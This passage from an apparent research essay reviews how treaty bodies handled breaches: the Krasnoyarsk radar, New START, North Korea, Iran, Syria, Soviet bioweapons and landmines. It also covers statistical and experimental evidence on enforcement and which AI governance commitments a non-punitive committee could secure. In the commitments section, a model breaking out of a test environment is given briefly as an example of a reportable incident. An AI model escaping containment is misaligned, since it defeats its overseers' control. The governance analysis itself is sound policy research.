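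The commission also clarified vague rules. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode" without defining the phrase. In a 1978 statement, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission*, the two sides agreed that a radar would not count as tested in this mode merely because a missile crossed its field of view during the radar's normal operation.

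This record supports the managerial view, but the State Department had a reason to make it look good, because the Carter administration was asking the Senate to approve SALT II. Most of the concessions also gave up little. The commission could not supply a rule that the parties had failed to agree on. In 1972 the United States wanted to limit heavy missiles, but the Soviet Union refused to define "heavy". When the Soviet Union later deployed the large SS-19, American officials complained in the commission but conceded that the missile broke no rule. Negotiators settled the definition in SALT II.

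### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The commission faced a much harder case in 1983, when American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in central Siberia. Earlier American complaints had mostly concerned grey areas of the ABM Treaty (*A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, 2000), but the United States called the radar a gross violation. The commission could not send inspectors, and through years of discussion there the Soviet Union continued to claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

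It could still settle smaller matters. In June 1985, while the dispute was still unresolved, the two sides agreed not to run air-defence equipment at a test range during certain missile launches, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (1985).

The Soviet position shifted under Mikhail Gorbachev. His government let a group of American congressmen tour the site in September 1987 and stopped construction the next month. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. This was a large concession to ask in return for ending a breach, because President Reagan wanted to remain free to pursue space-based defences.

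A meeting to review the treaty broke up in August. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that the United States declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" while the radar stood and said it might call the radar a material breach. Moscow then proposed turning the site into an international space centre. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told his American counterpart that demolition would be a pity. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* complained that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract a confession that the Soviets refused to give. Public accusation had raised the pressure on Moscow but also made backing down more embarrassing.

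In September 1989 Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the radar was for early warning after all, and that planners had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). Gorbachev promised to remove it without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it had been "an open violation" of the treaty. By May 1990 the Soviets had begun dismantling it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

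Shevardnadze said the decision would benefit Moscow by saving the ABM Treaty, clearing the way for a strategic arms agreement and strengthening Soviet complaints about American radars in Greenland and England, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The American refusal to conclude a new treaty therefore amounted to a sanction, and it would have had little effect on a leader who did not want the treaty.

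### The INF and New START commissions

The INF Treaty of 1987 had a similar body, the Special Verification Commission, which met when either side asked. It started with a great advantage over its predecessor because each country could inspect the other's sites. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. The commission met in 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in 2017. Russia at first claimed not to know which missile the Americans meant. Once they named it, Russia admitted that it existed but said its range was legal, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved, but this had no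 effect. It left the treaty in August 2019, and six years later Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium on deploying such missiles.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year. For a decade the arrangements worked well. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, and the commission had met 19 times.

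The United States and Russia had paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The treaty's commission last met in October 2021, and in August 2022 Russia suspended inspections to protest against American support for Ukraine, according to Defense News' *US accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Russia said its inspectors could not get proper access to American sites, which was the sort of problem the commission existed to solve. The two sides arranged a meeting in Cairo that November, but Russia called it off the day before and refused to set another date, the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports. The rules required a session within 45 days of the date requested, according to the same article, but they provided no way to make Russia attend.

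President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. American officials still judged that Russia "likely did not exceed" the treaty's warhead limit that year, according to Lawfare. Russia therefore seems to have broken the transparency rules but kept to the warhead limit, probably because exceeding it would have been expensive and the United States could have matched any increase.

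New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, but President Trump gave no formal reply, according to Geo News' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that by October Russia and the United States had no arms-limitation treaty, no talks on a new one and no tacit understanding.

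### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has a route to sanctions. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A serious problem moves up in stages:

1. Inspectors compare a country's declarations with its records, camera footage and samples, and ask it to explain any discrepancy.
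2. If the answers are inadequate, the agency's director general reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments.
3. The Board can find the country in non-compliance by majority vote and tell it to put matters right. It can also cut off technical assistance.
4. The Board reports the case to the UN Security Council.
5. The Council can impose sanctions if nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member vetoes them.

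Technical experts control the early stages, but governments decide whether there will be a penalty.

North Korea showed how long this can take. It joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated a tiny quantity of plutonium only once, but chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had done so more than once. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, then announced that it was leaving the treaty. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, but the Security Council only called on it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before the three months' notice expired.

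The United States then tried a bargain. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, and inspectors monitored it. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another way to make bomb material, and the arrangement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving the treaty with one day's notice, saying it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

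The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the Board's finding. The sanctions eventually banned most of the country's main exports. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions. The penalties came too late to show fairly whether enforcement works, but the delay came from the need for great-power agreement, and an AI treaty that relied on the Security Council would have the same problem.

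### Iran before and after the 2015 deal

An Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran did not. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, when the sanctions began, and had installed about 19,000 by 2013.

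American and European restrictions on oil and banking put much heavier pressure on Iran from 2012. In 2015 it agreed to strict limits and closer inspections in return for relief, and the agency repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. This is probably the best nuclear evidence for the mixed view. Sanctions helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but it accepted the limits only when the other side offered to lift the sanctions and let it keep some enrichment. Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was still complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

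On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. But Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, according to the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published.

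UN sanctions on Iran had meanwhile returned in late September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Permanent members could therefore use their veto to end the relief but not to block the sanctions. The clause solved the voting problem that had delayed action against North Korea, but Russia and China refused to accept the result, and Iran did not comply.

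The IAEA Board voted 23–3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, with eight countries abstaining. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China voted against the referral. The article dates a finding of non-compliance to June 2026, based on Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* instead traces the referral to the finding of June 2025. Russia and China could not prevent the Council from meeting, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, but they can block any new penalty.

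Iran's ambassador called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran later told the agency that inspections of its programme could not resume until the American military threat ended. Russia and China joined Iran in a similar statement, which the partisan Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar reported in detail in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026). It also refers to a second round of attacks in February 2026.

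Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes as a precedent for enforcing an AI agreement by force. The strikes damaged Iran's facilities, but seventeen months later the agency could not verify what had happened to Iran's uranium, including about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from bomb grade. The attacks made the breach harder to measure and gave Iran a new argument for keeping inspectors out. The lack of verification does not prove that Iran has diverted any of the uranium.

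### Syria's chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance. Member states can suspend a party's rights under the treaty and refer grave cases to the United Nations.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of attack. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb government targets, but then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries supplied ships, equipment and money to remove them, and the declared stockpile had been destroyed by January 2016. Help backed by a credible threat of force had removed most of Syria's chemical arsenal during a civil war.

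However, the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors kept finding traces of chemicals that Syria had not mentioned, and the government kept amending its account. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. Russia and China had vetoed UN sanctions that February, and in November Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation. The OPCW's members then voted to let the organization's own staff identify attackers.

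In April 2020 those investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. The OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the members voted 87–15 to suspend its voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. Losing its vote mattered very little to a government that American missile strikes had failed to make comply. Inspectors got better access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The following year the OPCW reported that more than 100 sites might be linked to the old programme.

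### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors and no compliance committee. A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and was one of the three governments that held its official copies. Around the time it signed, it was expanding a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons.

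In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials asked for an explanation the next year. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Nobody had a right to inspect the laboratory, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action in the Security Council.

The best evidence came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who fled to the West in October 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. That same month, Shevardnadze told parliament that Soviet policy was now to acknowledge mistakes, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. Britain and the United States pressed Gorbachev about the weapons programme, mostly in private, but he denied it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach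 in 1992 and ordered the work to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The American government still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Privacy had helped the Standing Consultative Commission deal with disputes over nets and silo shelters, because both sides could already see the objects in question. Consultation was much less useful when one side could deny that the object existed.

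### Help with landmines

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 relies on facilitation. Parties must destroy their stocks of anti-personnel mines within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. In 2014 they created a Committee on Cooperative Compliance, of five parties, which talks to governments accused of using mines and encourages them to investigate. The convention also allows fact-finding missions. It has no sanctions; at most, the parties may suggest taking a matter up under general international law.

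The Mine Ban Treaty has an excellent record on stockpiles. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the worst delays often had technical causes. Belarus missed its 2008 deadline with over three million Soviet mines still to destroy, which were dangerous to dismantle because they contained a toxic liquid explosive. The European Union paid for a special plant to destroy them, and Belarus finished in 2017.

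The committee has had less success with governments at war. Reports that Ukrainian forces had scattered mines around the city of Izium in 2022 led to questions and a promise of an investigation, but Ukraine was fighting an invader that had never joined the convention and used mines on a huge scale. In July 2025 Ukraine said it was suspending the convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. These withdrawals were lawful, so there was no breach for a committee to discuss. All five governments wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia, and it is hard to imagine a trade penalty that would have deterred them from leaving.

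### Which breaches ended

The table compares the main disputes. "Time to a response" runs from the accusation, finding or missed deadline to the event named.

| Case | Deliberate? | How others found out | Time to a response | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes | Satellites | 6 years to an admission | Yes |
| Russian cruise missile (INF) | Yes, according to Washington | American intelligence | 5 years to American withdrawal | No |
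| New START inspections | Yes, and openly | Russia announced it | Under a year to American countermeasures | No, though the warhead limit probably held |
| North Korea | Yes | Samples and satellites | 13 years to UN sanctions | Plutonium work stopped for 8 years, then resumed |
| Iran, 2005–2018 | Largely | Exiles and inspectors | 15 months to UN sanctions | Yes, after the 2015 deal |
| Iran since 2025 | Largely | Inspectors | 1 day to an attack, over 3 months to UN sanctions | No |
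| Syria after joining | Yes | Investigators and samples | 1 year to loss of its vote | Not under Assad |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | An accident and a defector | 12 years to an admission | Partly, but nobody can check |
| Belarusian mines | No | Its own reports | 9 years to completion | Yes |

Facilitation alone ended none of the deliberate breaches, but sanctions have a poor record too. North Korea built its arsenal under sanctions, Iran expanded enrichment under them for years, and Syria ignored the loss of its vote. Governments tended to change course when they wanted something the accuser could provide, such as a new arms treaty, fuel oil or sanctions relief. In the Soviet and Syrian cases, the change also required a new leader.

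The table probably makes penalties look weaker than they are, because it contains only governments that were willing to risk them. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up secret nuclear weapons programs in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which could have withdrawn its protection. The threat of penalties may have kept other governments from starting, but no one can count those cases. The threat of losing protection would not work on the United States or China, because neither depends on another country for it.

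Detecting breaches mattered as much as responding to them. Treaty inspectors uncovered much of what outsiders know about the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, while the Soviet biological programme, which no inspector could visit, stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. AI may be closer to the biological case because it is digital and hard to detect, a point made by critics of the nuclear comparison whom Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

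## Do enforcement provisions change outcomes? Comparisons across treaties and laboratory games

A case history shows what a government did after a warning or a sanction, but rarely what it would have done otherwise. Tallberg's figures on EU cases have this weakness because they include no governments that faced the same rules without a court. Researchers have tried to address this by comparing many treaties statistically and by having people play games that differ only in whether the players can punish each other.

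### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, according to Steven Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine, and that the team ended up analysing 53 treaties.

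Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few seemed to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour.

The team also compared four features of treaty design. Transparency mechanisms make parties share information, oversight mechanisms monitor them, complaint mechanisms hear grievances, and enforcement mechanisms penalise breaches. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better outcomes. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, conclude that future treaties outside these two areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms.

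If that is right, a facilitative committee is unlikely to succeed, because its main tools are reports, monitoring and complaints. But very few treaties support the conclusion.

### Two treaties out of 33

Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number of treaties in the synthesis that had enforcement mechanisms.

| Subject | Treaties studied | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
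| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

The test of the four design features left out trade and finance treaties. That left only two treaties with enforcement, both environmental, to compare with 31 without it. Anything else that set those two apart, such as a cheap technical solution or rich members, would look like an effect of enforcement. The synthesis also cannot show whether penalties would improve a security treaty, because it included no security treaties with penalties.

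The trade results do not settle the question either. Eleven of the twenty trade and finance treaties had no enforcement mechanism, yet the group as a whole did well. Down To Earth lists GATT among the best performers, although GATT members hardly ever authorised retaliation. Trade treaties may do well mainly because a government can respond to a broken promise by raising its own tariffs, whatever the treaty provides.

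The definition of enforcement also matters. Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan the team published before doing the work, also included "naming and shaming". Publishing the plan in advance shows that the researchers did not choose the comparison for its result. But if the final analysis kept the broader definition, some of the benefit could come from publicity, which a committee without sanctions can also use.

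To combine studies of subjects as different as torture and trade flows, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). If one treaty cuts pollution by 10%, with a standard error of 5 points, and another cuts it by 1%, with a standard error of half a point, both score 2. The method is good at showing whether there is evidence of some effect, but the score doesn't show how large the effect was.

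A treaty with no measurable effect may still have worked. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may not have had enough rigorous study, and five environmental treaties are a small sample of the hundreds that exist.

Even a larger sample would be hard to interpret, because states do not assign enforcement mechanisms at random. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, distinguishes benign problems, where states want the same thing, from malign ones, where their interests conflict. Some researchers think ozone was a benign problem for the European Community, and that this explains why its members met their targets so quickly. Comparing treaties with and without penalties will understate the effect of penalties if states attach them mostly to malign problems, which are harder to solve, and overstate it if states accept penalties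 only where they already expect to comply.

Treaties also differ in who joins them. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue that democratic leaders may avoid the more legally binding environmental agreements because their own voters would hold a breach against them. A treaty with weak obligations might therefore have a good record because it attracted conscientious members.

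### Did the treaty change them, or were they ready to sign?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this selection problem as an objection to the managerial view, and the political scientists Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein later debated it using data. A treaty that changes nothing can appear to work. Suppose 50 states dislike currency controls and use them in 20% of years, while another 50 use them in 80% of years. If the first 50 sign a treaty against controls and the others stay out, signatories will use controls 60 percentage points less often than non-signatories, even though no state has changed its behavior.

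Their dispute concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A country that accepts it promises, among other things, to let its residents buy foreign currency to pay for imports and other current transactions, and cannot formally take the promise back. The IMF neither directly rewards countries for accepting nor punishes them for declining. Simmons argued in 2000 that governments accept to reassure investors, who will trust them less if they break their word. Article VIII is therefore a useful test of whether concern for reputation can make governments keep a promise.

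The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed and non-signatories in 76%. After controlling for economic growth, trade conditions and other measured factors, Simmons found that signing reduced the likelihood of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked at what countries did before they signed. About four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. In those last four years, countries showed no detectable difference in behavior from signatories. This is roughly what the IMF's procedure would produce, because its staff usually encouraged a country to drop its restrictions first and then urged it to sign.

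A government's commitment to open markets is hard to measure, so von Stein tried to correct for it indirectly. Her model has one equation for whether a country signs and others for whether it restricts payments. Each includes the measured conditions plus a leftover term for everything unmeasured:

- inclination to sign = measured conditions + *u*
- inclination to restrict = measured conditions + *e*

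If *u* and *e* are unrelated, an ordinary comparison is sound. If whatever makes a country more likely to sign also makes it less likely to restrict, *u* and *e* are negatively correlated and an ordinary comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Von Stein estimated the correlation at −0.53 for signatories, on a scale from −1 to 1. After correction for this correlation, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect after that.

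Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select governments that are likely to comply and constrain them after they sign. Usually only governments that intend to comply will sign, but even they may be tempted to break the treaty later, for instance in a currency crisis, and those that have staked their reputations on complying will try harder to resist. They also thought that when governments bring their policies into line before signing, this could be an effect of the treaty, as they prepare for a promise they intend to keep.

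Von Stein had anticipated that last point. She noted that restrictions became more common again after the year of signing, which is odd if governments were protecting a new reputation. Countries that eventually signed had also used fewer restrictions long before they would have been preparing. Both facts fit her view better, though neither rules out some preparation.

The statistical criticism was more damaging. To make her model work, von Stein added a variable that equals one only in the years after a country signs. It predicts signing perfectly in those years, and Simmons and Hopkins point out that such a model then has no valid solution, even if the software reports an estimate. They also changed her assumptions one at a time. Setting the correlations to zero, which removes the correction for selection, raised the estimated effect only from 9.8 to 13.7 points for countries that had restricted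 payments the year before. Most of the gap between the two sides' estimates came from other choices, mainly how each handled the time since a country's last restriction.

This means that Simmons's original figure was fragile too. If she had handled time as von Stein did, she would have reported a difference of about 12 percentage points for countries one year past their last restriction. That is still a big difference in practice, since the chance of a relapse falls from 24% to 11%.

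Simmons and Hopkins then tried to match the 66 countries that signed with countries that had not signed but had the same recent record of restrictions and similar economies. They also matched countries on openness to foreign capital and GATT membership, as signs of political will. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66.

| Method | How much less likely restrictions became after signing |
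|---|---|
| Simmons's original comparison | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein's correction for selection | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then close to zero |
| Simmons and Hopkins' matching, year of signing | 17.7 points (between −0.7 and 35.6) |
| Simmons and Hopkins' matching, following year | 24.2 points (between 3.9 and 43.1) |

The ranges in the last two rows are very wide 95% confidence intervals. Matching also cannot account for unmeasured differences, and it excluded roughly a third of the signatories because they had no match. Still, Simmons and Hopkins have the stronger argument. The promise probably restrained some governments for the first year or two without formal penalties. The size of the effect is very uncertain, and the countries tested had mostly chosen when to sign.

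The dispute also affects how to read the treaty synthesis. Hoffman and colleagues found larger effects in studies that measured from signing than in those that measured from ratification, and no effects in those that measured from when the treaty took legal force. They suggest that negotiating and signing change what governments consider normal. Von Stein's evidence suggests instead that governments sign when they are already changing course, so a study that measures from signing would attribute some of those changes to the treaty.

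### Games with and without fines

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who plays under which rules. The standard design is a public-goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute to a common pot but each player does better by contributing less.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had people play in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round and could keep them or put them in a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributed, each kept 20. But if one player contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything, that player ended with 44 and the others with 24.

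The players spent ten rounds with no way to punish free-riders and another ten in which they could see what the others had contributed and pay to fine them. Each penalty point cut the target's income for that round by 10%. Because fining also cost the punisher money, purely selfish players would never do it, and the threat of fines should not have changed contributions.

The players fined each other anyway, mostly for contributing less than the rest. The table shows the average share of their tokens that players contributed.

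| Groups | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| New partners each round | About 19% | About 58% |
| Same partners throughout | About 38% | About 85% |

Without fines, contributions started fairly high and fell as people noticed that others were taking advantage of them. When there were fines and players kept the same partners, contributions rose, and by the final round more than 80% of players contributed everything. At first the fines cost groups more than the extra cooperation brought in. Groups gained overall only in the later rounds, when the threat of a fine was usually enough to keep people contributing.

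Unlike these players, the 84 students in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, could choose their rules. At the start of each of 30 rounds, students in sessions of 12 chose between a group where members could pay to punish or reward each other and a group where they couldn't. About a third picked the group with sanctions at first. By the last round, more than 90% were in it and contributed nearly all their tokens, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing.

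Each group in this experiment had its own pot, so a player who avoided the sanctions also gave up the benefits of the cooperation they produced, whereas a country that stayed out of Kyoto still benefited from other countries' emissions cuts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that states would come to accept sanctions once they saw them work. The migration result fits a trade agreement or a club that shares technology better than a treaty to reduce a danger that everyone faces.

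### Review without penalties

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a game much closer to the Paris Agreement in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Players had to jointly contribute enough money to avoid a large shared loss. They set a group target, announced what each would give, and then contributed. Some groups also had a review process in which players could judge one another's conduct, though the judgments cost nobody any money.

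Review tended to raise players' targets and pledges, but any increase in their contributions was small. The Paris record looks similar, since more plans did not bring a larger projected cut in emissions. Unlike the players, however, the Paris committee is not allowed to judge how ambitious the plans are.

Disapproval alone can increase cooperation for a while. In a 2003 experiment by David Masclet, Charles Noussair and colleagues, players could give each other points that expressed disapproval but had no effect on earnings. Contributions rose at first by about as much as they did with fines. In later rounds the fines worked better, presumably because players learned that they could ignore the points. A treaty committee that relies on naming might therefore be more effective in its first few cases than after governments have seen that being named has few consequences.

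### From students to governments

Experiments with students playing for small sums can show that a mechanism works as theory predicts or, in the case of the fines, that people punish when theory predicts they won't. But they can't show how large the effect would be between governments, which have to weigh elections, industries and alliances. Officials who might want to punish a breach out of anger would have to persuade colleagues who would rather keep exporting to the offender.

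The more serious differences are in the rules of the games. In Fehr and Gächter's version, every player saw exactly what the others had contributed, so nobody could cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. The players were also equally strong, and those who were fined could not retaliate. When Nikos Nikiforakis allowed retaliation in a 2008 experiment, players became less willing to punish free-riders and cooperation fell. That version is a much better model of the United States and China, since each could answer a sanction with one of its own.

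The results also depend on who is playing. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the fines game in 16 cities, and reported in 2008 that in some of them, including Athens and Muscat, many players fined people who had contributed more than they had. Fines increased cooperation much less in those cities. A similar problem arises among states when a government uses a compliance procedure to harass a rival that is following the rules.

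Both the experiments and the treaty synthesis broadly indicate that mechanisms that only produce information do little to change conduct, and that penalties help. The experiments are much better evidence for the effect of penalties.

Article VIII does not fit this pattern. If Simmons and Hopkins are right, governments kept a burdensome promise better after signing it, even though they faced no fine for breaking it. One likely reason is that private investors were watching and could move their money elsewhere without a committee's permission or each other's agreement. Nobody outside the game would have lent to the students on better terms because they had contributed. A treaty without sanctions may therefore work better than the games suggest when outsiders can see whether a government has kept its word and have their own reasons to care.

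## Which AI commitments could a facilitative committee secure?

Some AI commitments would be harder for outsiders to check than Article VIII was for investors. Anyone can read a country's law on AI audits, but a government might train a forbidden model without anyone abroad finding out. Commitments also differ in what a government gives up by keeping them and how much damage a breach could do before others responded. A committee that can only ask questions and offer help might therefore secure some commitments and have almost no influence over others.

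### Six commitments, from shallow to deep

Proposals for AI agreements contain six main kinds of commitment. The least demanding is reporting serious incidents, such as a model breaking out of a test environment. States could also share the results of safety tests, or pass laws requiring independent audits of AI companies. They could limit dangerous uses, for example by stopping models from helping people make chemical weapons. They could set a compute threshold and restrict or forbid training runs above it. The most demanding commitment is a pause, under which states would stop developing more capable models and restrict the research that leads to them.

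The order depends on the country. A country with no AI developers could join a pause without changing anything, but might have to hire staff to report incidents. The table gives a rough judgement of how each commitment could fail.

| Commitment | Why a state might breach it | Could others tell? | How soon could harm follow? | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Too few staff, embarrassment, a secret project | Sometimes, if a victim notices | Weeks, if the same fault exists elsewhere | Mostly, by reporting late |
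| Share test results | Trade secrets, military uses | They can see that results are missing, but rarely that they are misleading | Months | Mostly |
| Require audits by law | Industry lobbying, no trained auditors | Yes for the law, less so for how well it works | Months or years | Usually, by passing or enforcing the law |
| Limit dangerous uses | Military advantage, weak control over users | Often only after the use | Hours or days | Not if people have died |
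| Stay under a compute threshold | A lead over rivals | Probably for large sites, often not for small or hidden ones | Weeks or months after training | Only if nobody has copied the model |
| Pause | A bigger lead, because rivals have stopped | Almost never for small experiments | Months or years, perhaps with little warning | Possibly not at all |

Incident reporting is the most promising commitment for a facilitative committee to secure. Other developers can still learn from a report that arrives a few weeks late, and a government with no secret projects has little to gain by withholding one.

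Sharing test results is harder than it sounds, because there is no settled way to run the tests. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite the British government's AI Security Institute, which has said that such tests cannot currently certify a system as safe, and point out that changing a prompt can significantly change a model's score. Two honest governments could therefore test the same model and report different results. A committee could help them agree on common methods. But it would struggle with a government that chose prompts to make its model look harmless, because it could expose this only by running its own tests.

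A committee can easily check an audit law on paper, compare it with other countries' laws and offer help with drafting. It takes much longer to find out whether the auditors do their job, and legal powers achieve little if nobody uses them, as happened with Japan's nuclear regulator. Scholefield and colleagues would give an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable, but a facilitative committee would have to leave that decision to each government.

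How much a facilitative committee could do about dangerous uses of AI depends on whether the government is trying to prevent them or is behind them. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, notes that the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, has deep expertise and 193 member states but cannot make an AI company disclose its internal safety test results. A committee could help governments write laws requiring that disclosure, but it could do very little about a government that wanted chemical weapons for itself, as Syria's did.

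How much a compute threshold demands depends on where it is set and what happens above it. Proposals range from 10²¹ operations, in a review by Scholefield and colleagues, to 10²⁷, a million times higher, in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Some would ban training above the threshold, while others would only require a licence or monitoring. States might well comply with a duty to register very large training runs even if the committee had no penalties. A pause, or a low threshold that stopped work already under way, would give the leading states a strong reason to cheat.

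### What AI companies did in 2026

No treaty yet limits frontier AI, so most of the evidence on how developers treat inconvenient safety promises comes from companies.

In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Sofi thinks that such company rules will not survive competitive pressure without outside oversight, and that the companies essentially admit this in their own policy documents.

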